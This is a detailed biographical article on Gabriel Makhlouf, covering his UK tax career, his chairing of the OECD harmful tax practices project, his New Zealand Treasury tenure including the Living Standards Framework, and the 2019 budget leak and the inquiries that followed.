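# Gabriel Makhlouf: from the UK civil service and the New Zealand Treasury to the Central Bank of Ireland

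## Who is Gabriel Makhlouf, and what did he do in British government and at the OECD?

Gabriel Makhlouf (born 1960) is the Governor of the Central Bank of Ireland. He took office on 1 September 2019, after some 25 years in the British civil service, mostly in tax, and eight years running the New Zealand Treasury. The Government of Ireland nominated him for a second seven-year term in March 2026 (*Government nominates Gabriel Makhlouf for re-appointment as Governor of the Central Bank*), and that term began on 1 September 2026. As Governor, he sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro area. In November 2026 he was backing Philip Lane, his predecessor in Dublin, as a possible next president of the ECB, according to The Irish Times' *Makhlouf says Philip Lane would be ‘great’ candidate to succeed Lagarde* (2026).

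| Institution | What it does | Makhlouf's posts |
|---|---|---|
| Inland Revenue | Collected the UK's direct taxes, such as income tax, until 2005 | Tax inspector, from 1984; Director, International, 1998–2003; Director, Capital and Savings, 2003–05 |
| HM Treasury | Runs the UK's public finances and economic policy | Principal Private Secretary to the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Gordon Brown (dates unclear) |
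| OECD Committee on Fiscal Affairs | Brings together senior tax officials from member countries to prepare international tax standards | Chair, 2000–04 |
| HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) | Has collected UK taxes since 2005, when the Inland Revenue merged with Customs and Excise | Director, Debt Management and Banking, 2005–08; Director, Banking Services, from 2008; Director, Dispute Resolution, until 2010 |
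| New Zealand Treasury | Advises the New Zealand government on the economy and public finances | Deputy Chief Executive, 2010–11; Secretary to the Treasury, 2011–19 |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Serves as Ireland's central bank within the euro system and as its main financial regulator | Governor, since 2019 |

The dates of Makhlouf's directorships come from Scoop's *Appointment of Chief Executive and Secretary to the Treasury* (2011). In it, the State Services Commission, which employed New Zealand's public service chief executives, set out his record when it appointed him to head the Treasury.

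### From tax inspector to the Chancellor's office

Makhlouf's birthplace was Cairo, and he spent his early years moving from country to country with his father, a United Nations official. He took a degree in economics at the University of Exeter and a master's in industrial relations at Bath, then started work as a tax inspector in 1984, according to The Irish Times' *Who is Gabriel Makhlouf, Central Bank governor in waiting?*

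At some point he became Principal Private Secretary to Gordon Brown, who was Chancellor from 1997 to 2007. A principal private secretary, typically an official expected to rise to senior posts, runs the minister's office, controls which papers and people reach the minister, and passes the minister's wishes to the department.

It is unclear when he held the post. The New Zealand Treasury's biography of him, which interest.co.nz printed in 2011, gives the job title but no dates. The State Services Commission left the post out of its notice. Trevett (2019), in *From Egypt to pulling NZ's purse strings, just who is Gabriel Makhlouf?*, calls him only a "private secretary", which in a British ministry can also mean a more junior official in the same office.

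Makhlouf most likely served as Brown's Principal Private Secretary in the year or so after Labour's election victory in May 1997, because from 1998 until he left for New Zealand he held a series of directorships in the tax departments. Nick Macpherson was private secretary to Brown's Conservative predecessor, Kenneth Clarke, when Labour came in, according to Rentoul in *The Blair Years*. Tom Scholar, who later ran the Treasury, was Principal Private Secretary from 1998 to 2001, according to Nuffield College's *Tom Scholar*, which would leave room for Makhlouf between the two men. But Marrs (2016), profiling Scholar for a civil service magazine, described him as Brown's first Principal Private Secretary and put him in the job by 1997, which leaves no room for Makhlouf. A short spell in 1997–98 fits most of this evidence, but it is inferred from other people's dates.

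By 1998 Makhlouf was Director, International at the Inland Revenue, which also answered to Brown. According to its published plans, a board of commissioners managed it, and the board's chairman answered directly to the Chancellor for the department's performance and spending.

His main task there, according to his Treasury biography, was to negotiate a new tax treaty with the United States. Such treaties divide the right to tax cross-border income so that two governments do not both tax it in full. The new treaty, signed in 2001 and in force from 2003, replaced one from 1975. Under the old treaty, the United States could take 5 per cent of the dividends that an American subsidiary paid to its British parent company, or $5 million on a dividend of $100 million. The new treaty's best-known change was to remove this tax where the parent controlled at least 80 per cent of the subsidiary's votes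 and met certain other conditions.

### The OECD's campaign against harmful tax practices

In 2000 Makhlouf also became chair of the Committee on Fiscal Affairs at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body that then had about 30 members, most of them rich countries. He led the committee until 2004 while keeping his job in London. Most of his public statements as chair were about one project.

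The OECD had begun its harmful tax practices project in 1998, with Luxembourg and Switzerland abstaining. The concern was about businesses, such as banks and insurers, that can easily shift their profits to wherever tax is lowest. The government that loses the revenue then has to take more from wages, property and consumption. The project targeted tax havens outside the organisation and special low-tax regimes inside its member countries.

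The OECD considered a place a possible tax haven if it charged no tax, or only nominal tax, on income from financial and other mobile services. It then asked whether the place withheld information from foreign tax authorities, had opaque rules, or let foreigners set up companies that did no real business there. This last criterion, called "no substantial activities", became important later. The OECD applied similar tests of low tax, secrecy and opacity to tax regimes in member countries, and also checked for ring-fencing, where a country offers a tax break to foreign business while shielding its own economy from the effects.

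A working forum under the committee began with 47 possible tax havens. It sent them requests for information, met with each one, drafted factual reports for them to check, and reached its technical conclusions in November 1999. Much of the screening therefore took place before Makhlouf became chair. The committee confirmed the findings in May 2000, the OECD's council endorsed them on 16 June, and Makhlouf had to defend them.

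The OECD published the results in *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000), which named 35 jurisdictions as havens, from Andorra to Vanuatu. Six more had stayed off the list by promising reform in advance: Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta, Mauritius and San Marino. The 35 had until 31 July 2001 to make a similar promise, and until the end of 2005 to carry it out. Any that refused would go on a second list, of "uncooperative" havens, and member countries could then act against them together. For example, they could refuse tax deductions for payments to those havens, tax money on its way there, or cancel tax treaties with them.

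The same report identified 47 special regimes in member countries as "potentially harmful". The Irish Times' *Next Central Bank governor took aim at ‘harmful’ Irish tax practices* put the number of countries at 19, but the OECD's table and Owen (2002), in *Offshore Survey*, both give 21. The OECD had not yet judged whether any of the regimes were actually harmful, and had not examined their economic effects.

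Ireland was one of the 21. Its International Financial Services Centre in Dublin appeared under four headings (insurance, financing and leasing, fund management, and banking), and the Shannon Airport Zone under one. Companies in the Dublin centre paid tax at 10 per cent, while other companies in Ireland paid 24 per cent. Makhlouf told a news conference at the time that harmful tax competition "undermines the integrity of tax systems" and weakens the power of elected governments to provide what their citizens voted for. The Irish Times recalled the remark nineteen years later, when the Irish cabinet approved him as Governor.

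Ireland closed the gap by lowering its general rate. By 2006, The Irish Times noted, companies inside and outside the centre paid the same 12.5 per cent. The OECD had said from the start that it did not want to dictate tax rates, so its complaint did not cover a low rate open to everyone.

### The American objection and the narrower demands of 2001

The campaign's opponents did not believe that assurance. The Nobel prize-winner Milton Friedman and 199 other economists wrote to President George W. Bush asking him to "pull the plug". According to International Tax Review's *Milton Friedman criticizes OECD initiative*, they argued that the OECD was building a "tax cartel". On this view, high-tax countries were working together to force havens to rewrite their tax and privacy laws, so that they could more easily tax people's income a second time when it was saved and invested. These economists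 saw tax competition as a useful check on governments, much as price competition is on firms. The OECD replied that it wanted financial transparency and the exchange of information, and did not want to make taxes the same everywhere.

The two sides disagreed about whether havens attract business through low tax or secrecy. The word "cartel" has some force if havens offer low tax, because pressure on them is then pressure against low tax. If they offer secrecy, the pressure only helps other countries enforce their own laws. The OECD's criteria in June 2000 covered both, so a haven had to worry about its secrecy and also about companies that came for the tax rate and did little else there.

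The United States then changed its position. In May 2001 Paul O'Neill, Bush's Treasury Secretary, declined to support any effort to tell other countries how to set their taxes. This seriously weakened the effort, since joint measures against havens would have little effect without the largest economy. International Tax Review doubted that the other members would go ahead alone.

In November 2001 the OECD cut back its demands:

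- It stopped using the "no substantial activities" criterion to decide which havens were uncooperative. A haven now had to promise only transparency and effective exchange of information.
- It moved the deadline for promises to 28 February 2002.
- It gave those that promised a year, instead of six months, to draw up a plan.
- It agreed that joint measures would not hit uncooperative havens any sooner than they hit member countries with harmful regimes of their own.

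Makhlouf presented these as improvements that came out of a year of "extensive and constructive dialogue" with the jurisdictions. BFSB's *Current Status of OECD's Harmful Tax Practices Initiative*, a summary from the financial industry's promotional body in the Bahamas, includes his remarks. Owen said more bluntly that the OECD was responding to the change in American policy. The talks were real, and the extra time for planning looks like something the havens would have asked for. But Owen's account better explains the central concession, dropping everything except transparency and information, because that concession closely matches the American objection and came six months after it.

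The retreat also annoyed some members. Belgium and Portugal abstained from the November report because, they later said, the OECD had relaxed its demands on havens but still applied the ring-fencing criterion to its own members.

### Thirty-one promises and seven refusals

Only 11 jurisdictions had made commitments by November 2001: the original six, plus Aruba, Bahrain, the Isle of Man, the Netherlands Antilles and the Seychelles. Over the winter OECD officials travelled to the Caribbean, the Pacific and elsewhere to explain what a commitment would involve, and in January Makhlouf said the 11 were already helping to write a model agreement for exchanging information, according to BFSB.

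By April the number had risen to 31. Makhlouf (2002), in *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens*, called this "the real success of the project so far". Seven jurisdictions had refused and went on the list: Andorra, Liberia, Liechtenstein, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Nauru and Vanuatu.

Together these make 38, three more than the 35 havens of June 2000. The 35 did not include the six places that had made promises in advance, and adding them gives 41. Three then dropped out. Tonga had changed its practices by November 2001 and no longer met the definition. Barbados and the Maldives were still uncommitted at that point, but neither appears among the promises or the refusals afterwards.

 

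The project received 20 promises in five months, compared with 11 in its first three and a half years, but the terms had become much easier. A haven could now keep its zero tax rate and its brass-plate companies if it gave information to foreign tax authorities when they asked. This change greatly weakened the "cartel" charge, but not the complaint about privacy.

The havens had a different complaint. They thought it unfair for a small island to give up secrecy if a large financial centre did not, because the money would simply move. Makhlouf accepted the point, writing "We understand those concerns", but answered that so many centres had now signed up to the same principles that the playing field was already much more level. Joint measures, which would not start before April 2003, would stop the holdouts from profiting.

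This answer was weak because two OECD members with large financial centres, Switzerland and Luxembourg, had abstained from the whole project. The OECD (2004) reported that 40 of the participating governments met in Ottawa in October 2003 and agreed that a global level playing field did not yet exist. The same report was more positive about the members' own regimes. Countries had abolished or were abolishing 18 of the 47, had amended 14, and had persuaded the committee that 13 were harmless. Two, in Switzerland and Luxembourg, remained unsettled.

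By early 2004, most of the committed jurisdictions had abolished or immobilised bearer shares, which hide the owner because they belong to whoever holds the paper. But only some had signed or begun negotiating agreements to exchange information.

The list of seven shrank slowly. Vanuatu made its commitment in May 2003 and Nauru that December. Liberia and the Marshall Islands followed in 2007. Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco did not commit until 2009, when governments were pressing hard on bank secrecy after the financial crisis. The OECD removed these three that May, which left the list empty five years after Makhlouf had left the chair.

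### Debt collection and the government's bank

In 2003 Makhlouf moved from international tax to the Inland Revenue's Capital and Savings directorate. He then moved from policy to operations in the 2005 merger that created HMRC. As Director, Debt Management and Banking, he ran one of the new department's largest units, with around 10,000 people at 140 sites, according to the biography in interest.co.nz. The unit collected tax payments and chased people and companies that had not paid.

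He was also responsible for the Government Banking Service, which provided accounts to more than 900 departments, agencies and other public bodies. Commercial banks handled the everyday payments under contract, while the balances were held together at the Bank of England. Pooling the balances saves money by reducing how much the Treasury has to borrow. If one department holds £100 million that it will not need until Friday, and another has to pay out £100 million today, the pooled cash covers the payment and the Treasury borrows nothing. If the departments had separate accounts at separate banks, the Treasury might have to borrow for the second department while the first one's cash sat unused.

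Makhlouf became Director, Banking Services in 2008 and ended his British career as Director, Dispute Resolution. In March 2010 he joined the New Zealand Treasury as one of its two deputy chief executives. Trevett reported that Makhlouf had been headhunted, and he told an interviewer that he had never considered New Zealand before the offer.

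## What did he change as head of the New Zealand Treasury?

Makhlouf's main project at the New Zealand Treasury was the Living Standards Framework, a way of judging policy by present and future wellbeing as well as output and income. He also managed the aftermath of a costly company collapse, and his officials advised on a new mandate for the central bank.

He became Acting Secretary to the Treasury on 1 June 2011, when John Whitehead left, and began a five-year term on 28 June. In 2016 the State Services Commissioner reappointed him until 27 June 2019, according to the New Zealand Gazette (2016).

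The Secretary runs the department and advises the finance minister on the economy, tax and spending. Ministers make the decisions, and the Secretary carries them out even if the Treasury advised against them. The Secretary also stays when the government changes. Makhlouf served Bill English and Steven Joyce of the centre-right National Party, and then Labour's Grant Robertson from October 2017. In May 2017 his officials estimated the effects of Joyce's package for families, and in December they estimated the effects of Labour's replacement.

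### South Canterbury Finance

In October 2008, during the global financial crisis, a Labour government guaranteed deposits at banks and finance companies, up to 1 million New Zealand dollars per depositor. Officials designed the scheme in one day. They knew finance companies, which were riskier than banks, would be a problem, because savers with a state guarantee could seek the highest interest rate and ignore the danger. Deposits at one large lender, South Canterbury Finance, grew by 25 per cent in four months.

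The company failed on 31 August 2010, five months after Makhlouf arrived as a deputy chief executive. He was responsible for the team that ran the guarantee, among other things, and the State Services Commission, in a notice in Scoop, credited him with carrying out the strategy for dealing with the collapse.

A court had ruled that the state owed interest on each deposit until it paid the claim, so depositors could earn more by claiming late. The Treasury thought this could cost $170 million to $240 million or more. The state therefore paid the company's trustee in full on the first day, for all 30,404 depositors. This included some who had not qualified for the guarantee, such as people connected with the company, because checking eligibility would have taken time while interest mounted. The state also paid off the creditors who ranked ahead of it, which gave it control of the receivership.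 The Treasury estimated that paying early saved about $109 million net.

*The Treasury* (2011), a report by New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General, judged this the best option available. It was more critical of the scheme's early months, when Makhlouf was still in Britain and the Treasury began planning for payouts only a week before the first company failed.

He bears more responsibility for what followed. The Auditor-General had asked the Treasury to write down its reasoning on South Canterbury Finance and to review major projects formally once they ended. The financial journalist Vaughan reported that by 2014, with Makhlouf in charge, it had done neither for the guarantee. The Treasury answered that the scheme was too unusual to offer many lessons for a future one, and that other work was covering the specific lessons. This answer is not very convincing, given the cost. The state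 had paid out $1.58 billion and the receiver recovered $774.6 million, so taxpayers lost about $805 million. In 2010 English had expected the whole guarantee programme to cost $300–400 million after fees, according to the New Zealand Government's *Ministerial Statement to Parliament on South Canterbury Finance*.

### Monetary policy, financial stability and fiscal policy

The Government of Ireland credits Makhlouf with overseeing "reforms" in all three areas. The Central Bank of Ireland's *The Commission* credits him with leading "reviews", which fits the evidence better because ministers made the main decisions and some of the changes came after he left.

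The clearest change was in monetary policy. A 1989 law had given the Reserve Bank of New Zealand one goal, stable prices, and made its governor solely responsible for interest rates. Labour wanted to add employment as a goal and give interest rate decisions to a committee that included outsiders. The government put both changes into the terms of reference for a review in November 2017, so the Treasury could advise only on how to make them.

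The hard question was what the bank should do when the two goals conflict. If the world oil price jumps, for example, prices rise and the economy slows. Raising interest rates would hold prices down but deepen the slowdown, while cutting them would ease the slowdown but push prices up.

The New Zealand Treasury's *Reserve Bank Act review* (2018) compared three options for the goals of price stability and employment: leave them unranked, put price stability first over the medium term, or make employment clearly secondary. "At the margin", the Treasury preferred the second option, because people might read unranked goals as a weaker commitment to low inflation. The New Zealand Treasury's follow-up paper on the details, *Reserve Bank Act Review* (2018), shows that Cabinet instead chose wording that matched the unranked option. But Cabinet accepted the Treasury's phrase "maximum sustainable employment"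 and its proposal for a non-voting Treasury observer on the committee.

The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*, which took full effect by April 2019, gave interest rate decisions to a seven-member committee. It also made the finance minister responsible for setting the bank's detailed targets after hearing its advice. Previously, the minister and the governor had agreed on them.

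The reform changed the law more than it changed the bank's practice. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, objected that officials had not shown any neglect of employment under the old Act. Adrian Orr, the incoming governor, similarly said in a statement from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand (2018) that the bank had long taken employment into account and would now have to do so openly. The bank had also used an internal committee since 2013, although the governor kept a veto. The Treasury argued that a legal requirement would last longer than an informal practice. A National-led government removed the employment goal in December 2023, after less than five years, but kept the committee.

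On financial stability, the Treasury signed a memorandum with the Reserve Bank on how they would work together, and planned for bank failures with its Australian counterpart. It also handled its next corporate rescue better. After the Christchurch earthquake of February 2011, the insurer AMI asked for state support. The government agreed to take control only if AMI could not find an investor in time. Another insurer eventually bought the healthy part of the business for $380 million, and the state took over the earthquake claims. According to Vaughan, the Auditor-General called this response carefully thought out.

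The larger reform, deposit insurance, came after Makhlouf's time at the Treasury. New Zealand was the only OECD country without it. Ministers agreed to it in principle in June 2019, the month he left, and Parliament passed the law in 2023.

His part in fiscal reform is the hardest to establish. Labour and the Greens set the main target of his last years, cutting net public debt to 20 per cent of GDP, in an agreement before the 2017 election. The Treasury's own changes were mostly to its reporting. It applied the Living Standards Framework first to its long-term forecasts of the public finances, and then to its assessment of what the state owns and owes.

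### The error in the child poverty estimates

In December 2017 the Treasury estimated that Labour's Families Package would lift 88,000 children out of poverty by 2021. It counted children as poor if their household had less than half the median income, adjusted for household size. On 17 January 2018 Makhlouf announced that the estimate was probably too high and apologised (New Zealand Treasury, *Coding error in the Treasury's poverty-reduction projections*, 2018).

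The corrected figure was 64,000, according to the New Zealand Treasury's *Treasury corrects coding error in child-poverty projections* (2018). The estimate for Joyce's earlier package fell from 49,000 to 33,000. The percentages published with these numbers imply that the model had also overestimated the initial number of poor children, at about 183,000 instead of 156,000.

The mistake was in one line of a module of about 1,000 lines, which the Treasury had added to improve its estimates for a housing subsidy, as the statistics blog StatsChat explained in *Predicting the future* (2018). A senior statistician from outside the modelling team had reviewed the method, but nobody noticed the faulty line.

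No family's payments changed. But Robertson had been promoting the package with the wrong number, and he had "choice but unrepeatable words" for Makhlouf, according to Smellie's *Robertson's unrepeatable rocket for Treasury* (2018). Makhlouf commissioned an independent review. In May, the Treasury said the review had helped show where the department needed to improve, according to RNZ's *Treasury review of botched estimates* (2018).

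### The Living Standards Framework

Governments usually track progress by GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year, but GDP misses a good deal. If a country fells a forest and sells the timber, its GDP goes up by the value of the sale, with no deduction for the loss of the forest.

The Treasury was circulating a version of the framework by August 2011, so the work must have started under Whitehead, before Makhlouf took over. Makhlouf was already promoting it under the National government in his lecture *Growing Our Economic Capital* (New Zealand Treasury, 2016). Labour's arrival in government sped up the work.

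The framework covers wellbeing today and the resources that future wellbeing will depend on. For the first, the Treasury borrowed the OECD's measures, which include health, income and social connection, and added cultural identity, according to What Works Wellbeing. For the second, it used four "capitals", which Makhlouf (2017) defined in *Intergenerational Wellbeing*, another lecture:

- **Natural capital** is the environment that supports life and work, such as soil, water, plants, animals and minerals.
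- **Human capital** is people's skills, knowledge, and physical and mental health.
- **Social capital** is the norms and ties that hold a society together, such as trust, the rule of law and the relationship between the Crown and Māori.
- **Financial and physical capital** is what people have built or saved, such as houses, roads, factories and financial assets.

A government can make people better off today by running down one of these stocks. The framework is supposed to make that visible.

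Makhlouf's own example was polluted rivers. Suppose a government is considering limits on farm run-off into a river. To use invented numbers, the limits would cost farmers $100 million and save $80 million in water treatment and lost tourism. A conventional cost-benefit test adds up the effects in dollars, so the limits fail by $20 million. A careful analyst would also try to put a price on a cleaner river, for example by asking people what they would pay for it. But some effects are very hard to price, and analysts tend to leave those out.

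Under the framework, officials would report these effects even if nobody had put a price on them. The river would keep deteriorating, leaving less natural capital for the next generation. Local people might also conclude that the authorities had let farmers spoil it for profit, and trust would fall. Officials would still count the farmers' lost income, under financial capital. The minister could then see what the country would give up to save the $20 million.

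Some critics said the framework was too vague to guide policy, because the minister still would not know whether the river was worth it. Others said it assumed social values that officials should not choose. Makhlouf called this "a false dilemma". He argued that advice on health or welfare spending always involves values, so it is better to handle them consistently. The framework would not remove the tensions between goals, but it would help ministers weigh them, and elected politicians would still make the choices.

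This answers the complaint about values well, but it answers the complaint about vagueness less well, because two officials could agree on every effect of the run-off limits and still give opposite advice, and nobody could tell from the framework which was wrong.

The Treasury chose a dashboard of separate indicators, as its paper *The Treasury Approach to the Living Standards Framework* (2018) explained. Combining them into a single score would have meant deciding in advance how much each part of life matters. In the same paper, the Treasury acknowledged that the framework suited broad strategy better than decisions on individual programmes, and that national indicators might not show the effect of a single policy. Cost-benefit tests were therefore still needed.

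The dashboard came out in December 2018. It covered current wellbeing, the four capitals, and differences between groups of people. New Zealanders were above the OECD median for life satisfaction and support from friends and family, but below it for feeling safe, according to the New Zealand Treasury (2018). Trust in government institutions had improved. The Treasury did not have enough data to show trends in the other measures of social capital, although the framework was meant to make such things visible.

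### The wellbeing budget

Robertson presented the "wellbeing budget" on 30 May 2019, two days after the opposition published parts of it. Ministers had used the Treasury's wellbeing evidence and other expert advice to choose five priorities: mental health, child wellbeing, opportunities for Māori and Pacific people, productivity, and a low-emissions economy. Departments that wanted new money had to explain how their proposals would affect wellbeing and the four capitals. The best-known result was a $1.9 billion package for mental health.

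Makhlouf's Treasury supplied the evidence and the method, while ministers chose the priorities and decided how much to spend on each. In 2020, after he had left, Parliament required governments to set out their wellbeing objectives as part of the budget process. The Treasury revised the framework in 2021. According to the New Zealand Government's *Living Standards Framework*, the Treasury now uses "capital" only for financial and physical assets, because people, society and nature matter for more than their contribution to production.

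## What went wrong with the 2019 New Zealand budget, and how did it affect his appointment in Ireland?

The President of Ireland signed the warrant making Makhlouf Governor of the Central Bank of Ireland on 14 May 2019. Two weeks later, parts of New Zealand's budget leaked through a fault in the Treasury's website, and Makhlouf told the public that someone had hacked it. The affair damaged his reputation and led to calls in Dublin to reconsider his appointment, but the Irish government kept him.

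### The competition in Dublin

The post was vacant because Philip Lane was moving to the ECB's Executive Board. A search firm contacted 87 people, and 19 applied, according to The Irish Times' *Gabriel who?* Some British officials reportedly thought it wrong to apply while working on Brexit. Five candidates, three of them Irish, reached the final interview and took psychometric tests.

Sharon Donnery, the bank's deputy governor, was the favourite and would have been the first woman to lead it. Makhlouf had not featured in press speculation. The interview panel recommended him, and the cabinet approved him on 1 May. He was the first non-Irish national chosen in the bank's 76 years, though the law did not restrict the Governor's citizenship, according to the Government of Ireland's *Government nominates Gabriel Makhlouf for appointment as new Governor*. The Irish Times reported that the Taoiseach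 (prime minister), Leo Varadkar, defended the choice, saying the post "should go to the best candidate" and that the competition had been open to people of any nationality or gender, inside or outside the bank.

### How the budget leaked

New Zealand keeps its budget secret until the finance minister presents it. In 2019, the minister was due to present it at 2pm on Thursday 30 May. The Treasury had prepared a copy of its website and was adding budget documents to it as staff finished them. The public could not open this copy, which would replace the live site on budget day.

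The fault was in the search function. A site's search engine usually looks up words in an index, a stored record of the text on its pages. The copy had inherited the live site's settings, so both sites used the same index, and anyone searching the live site could get results from the unreleased budget. Clicking on a result brought up an "access denied" message, but the results page showed a few lines of the document.

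Staff of the opposition National Party noticed this. They searched for "2019/2020" followed by a kind of spending, such as "purchase of assets", according to interest.co.nz's *Treasury concedes it wasn't unlawfully hacked*. Global Government Forum's *NZ Treasury errors led to budget leak, inquiry finds* (2020) put the total at 1,923 searches between 25 and 28 May. Each search returned only a fragment, so the staff had to piece the text together.

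### From "hacked" to "unauthorised access"

*Investigation into actions and statements of Mr Makhlouf* (Ombler, 2019) gives the fullest account of the next two days and includes a timeline. National published its first budget details at 10am on Tuesday 28 May. At 1pm Makhlouf told the finance minister, Grant Robertson, that the Treasury's IT staff did not think the website was the source but were still checking. Within minutes the web team found that it could be, and by about 3pm they had switched off the fragments.

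At 4:31pm National mentioned the government's plans for new laws, which the Treasury stored elsewhere, so staff could not yet rule out a second source. But by 5:25pm the search logs showed that the budget material could have come from the website, and that one of the internet addresses belonged to the Parliamentary Service, which supports members of parliament and their staff.

The Treasury's chief information officer then rang the National Cyber Security Centre, part of New Zealand's electronic intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB). He described the searches, and the person on call said it was a "100% Police matter". The police rang the Treasury at 6:14pm, and Makhlouf confirmed the referral. At 8:02pm the Treasury announced it had evidence that its systems had been "deliberately and systematically hacked". It said it had gone to the police on the centre's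 advice.

Nobody had shown the statement to the centre. At 9:02pm the head of the GCSB, Andrew Hampton, texted Makhlouf that this was not a hack and that the Treasury needed to correct the statement. Makhlouf rang him and they disagreed about what "hack" meant. The Treasury left the statement unchanged.

Ministers repeated the claim. Robertson asked National not to publish any more of the material, because the Treasury believed it came from "a systematic hack". The deputy prime minister, Winston Peters, accused National of using illegally acquired information, according to The Irish Times' *Incoming Central Bank governor ‘told leak was not a hack’*.

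On Wednesday morning Makhlouf gave four broadcast interviews. He now mostly avoided the word "hack" and used a comparison he had thought of at about 4:30am. He asked listeners to imagine important papers in a locked room, where one bolt had a weakness the owner did not know about. Someone had attacked that bolt "over 2000 times" until it broke.

The police commissioner rang at 1:40pm to say this was aggressive searching but not a crime. Andrew Geddis, a law professor at Otago University, gave the likely reasoning in RNZ's *Budget breach didn't break the law* (2019). Using a computer system without permission is an offence in New Zealand, but people have implicit permission to use a public search bar.

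Makhlouf suggested announcing the police decision on Friday so that it would not interfere with the budget. Robertson's office wanted it announced before the budget, and the Treasury published a statement at 5:05am on Thursday. The statement explained the shared index and no longer mentioned hacking, but Makhlouf still called the searches "unacceptable behaviour".

Four hours later National's leader, Simon Bridges, showed reporters how the searches worked. He said the Treasury had "sat on a lie" and called for Makhlouf and Robertson to resign. Robertson said he was "very disappointed" that the Treasury had not found out more before going to the police. That afternoon he presented the wellbeing budget.

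### The Ombler investigation

On 5 June the State Services Commissioner, Peter Hughes, who was Makhlouf's employer, asked his deputy John Ombler to investigate. Ombler had to finish by 27 June, because Makhlouf would then leave the Treasury and the commissioner's authority. He interviewed Makhlouf and his staff, the GCSB, the police, Robertson and National's leaders. A former Solicitor-General reviewed Ombler's work.

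Ombler applied three tests:

- **Good faith** meant honesty or sincerity of intention.
- **Reasonableness** meant that Makhlouf could justify a decision as rational and proportionate, given what he knew at the time. It did not have to be the best decision.
- **Political neutrality** meant doing the job without bias towards any party.

Makhlouf passed the first and third tests on everything he did. The results on reasonableness were mixed:

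| What Makhlouf did | Reasonable? | Ombler's main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Advised Robertson | Yes | The advice was accurate on what he knew, and he had to act quickly |
| Referred the matter to the police | Yes | The cyber security centre had called it a police matter, and he had taken legal advice |
| Said the systems had been "deliberately and systematically hacked" | No | He had not consulted the GCSB, which would probably have led him to choose other words |
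| Compared the searches to an attack on a bolt | No | It implied force, but the searchers had used a public search bar |
| Issued Thursday's statement | No | It focused on the searchers more than on the Treasury's failure, and applied budget secrecy too widely |

Ombler faulted Makhlouf for publishing a term as loaded as "hacked" without asking the government's own experts, but accepted that it was reasonable to rely on Oxford's definition, which covers any unauthorised access to data. Makhlouf's team had looked at that definition before the statement went out. New Zealand law does not define the word, and Collins defines it more narrowly, as breaking into a system.

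The bolt comparison is harder to defend. By Wednesday morning Makhlouf had known for more than 12 hours that the material could have come from the website's search function, and for nine hours that the head of the GCSB rejected the word "hack". The comparison also wrongly implied that the 2,000 searches wore down a barrier until it gave way. A search with the right wording worked, and the searchers needed many because each returned so little.

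Ombler thought Makhlouf had decided early that the searchers' behaviour was unacceptable, and had then interpreted everything on that basis. Makhlouf believed anyone who saw a fragment and was refused the full document should have realised there was a mistake and reported it. Ombler called this an ethical position, not a legal one. The convention of budget secrecy binds ministers and public servants, and Makhlouf was wrong to hold everyone else to it.

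Ombler was probably most generous to Makhlouf in his finding on the advice to Robertson. The facts Makhlouf gave were accurate, but two of the minister's staff left the Tuesday evening meeting believing that someone had broken into the copied website, which was far more serious than what had happened. Ombler acknowledged that they might have challenged the word "hacking" if Makhlouf had been clearer about the Treasury's own error.

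### National's charges against him

National accused Makhlouf of something worse than poor judgement. In a letter to Ombler, its deputy leader, Paula Bennett, made several charges, and he rejected each of them:

- **Makhlouf knew by 6pm on Tuesday that it was not a hack.** National said the GCSB had already told the Treasury that this was an "information management issue". The GCSB told Ombler that it did not discuss that phrase with the Treasury until after the 8:02pm statement.
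- **He called the police to gag the opposition.** Ombler found that Makhlouf suspected a crime, followed advice, and did not know who had done the searching.
- **The Treasury knew that National was responsible.** It had the Parliamentary Service address, and its solicitor had looked up a National staff member on LinkedIn. But the address did not identify a person or a party. The solicitor had found the staff member's name in a document that National itself had published, which showed only who wrote the document.
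- **His words pointed to National anyway.** Ombler found that Makhlouf had repeatedly refused to link the party to the searches when interviewers pressed him.

The evidence supports Ombler on the first charge, because the timing of the GCSB's advice is well documented. It is less favourable to Makhlouf on the third. A parliamentary IP address did not prove that National had carried out the searches, but it strongly suggested that the searcher was in New Zealand. Makhlouf nevertheless told Robertson that evening that he could not rule out foreign actors.

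National also complained about the delay in correcting the story. The Treasury published its explanation 33 hours after the "hacked" statement. Ombler judged that Makhlouf had all the relevant facts by 4:30pm on Wednesday, and that 12 hours was reasonable for drafting a statement and consulting other agencies. Ombler did not criticise the proposal to wait until Friday. If Robertson's office had agreed to it, the Treasury would have left its claim uncorrected on budget day, and the public would have had the explanation only from National.

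### Hughes's criticism and a limited apology

Hughes accepted all the findings and added that he expected a chief executive to take personal responsibility in public when something went wrong, whatever anyone else had done. "He did not do that," Hughes said of Makhlouf in a statement from the State Services Commission (2019), which also described Makhlouf's handling of the leak as "a clumsy response to a serious issue".

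Makhlouf received no formal penalty. The government's lawyers had advised that his conduct was not a sackable offence, and Hughes thought a reprimand would be "meaningless" because it was Makhlouf's last day, according to RNZ's *Budget breach report* (2019). Hughes said the real burden would be the damage to Makhlouf's reputation.

Makhlouf had told Ombler that he disagreed with the critical findings and believed he had acted reasonably throughout. In a statement that day, he called the investigation thorough and fair, and said he was pleased that his honesty and integrity were "not in question". The NZ Herald noted that he apologised for the failure to keep the budget secure, but not for what he had said about it.

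### The Bestwick inquiry

A separate inquiry into how the fault arose began in June 2019 under Murray Jack, but Hughes shut it down in November because a team member had not declared a conflict of interest. Jenn Bestwick took over, and Hughes released her findings on 28 February 2020.

Bestwick traced the problem to 2014, when the Treasury commissioned a new website. To save time and money, it left out the system for publishing the budget. The Treasury added the system back shortly before the 2018 budget, in what she called a "rushed, sub-optimal solution". The same weakness therefore existed in 2018, but she found no sign that anyone had used it.

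Bestwick also criticised how the Treasury's executives ran the process. Nobody senior oversaw it from start to finish. Staff had concerns about security but did not escalate them, and teams made risky decisions without senior approval, sometimes because they could not get it. Managers felt they had to deliver whatever people asked of them. According to 1News' *‘Not their finest hour’* (2020), she reported a belief inside the Treasury that running its core operations mattered less than policy work. Hughes said the leaders had been right to focus on the big economic questions but "got the balance wrong".

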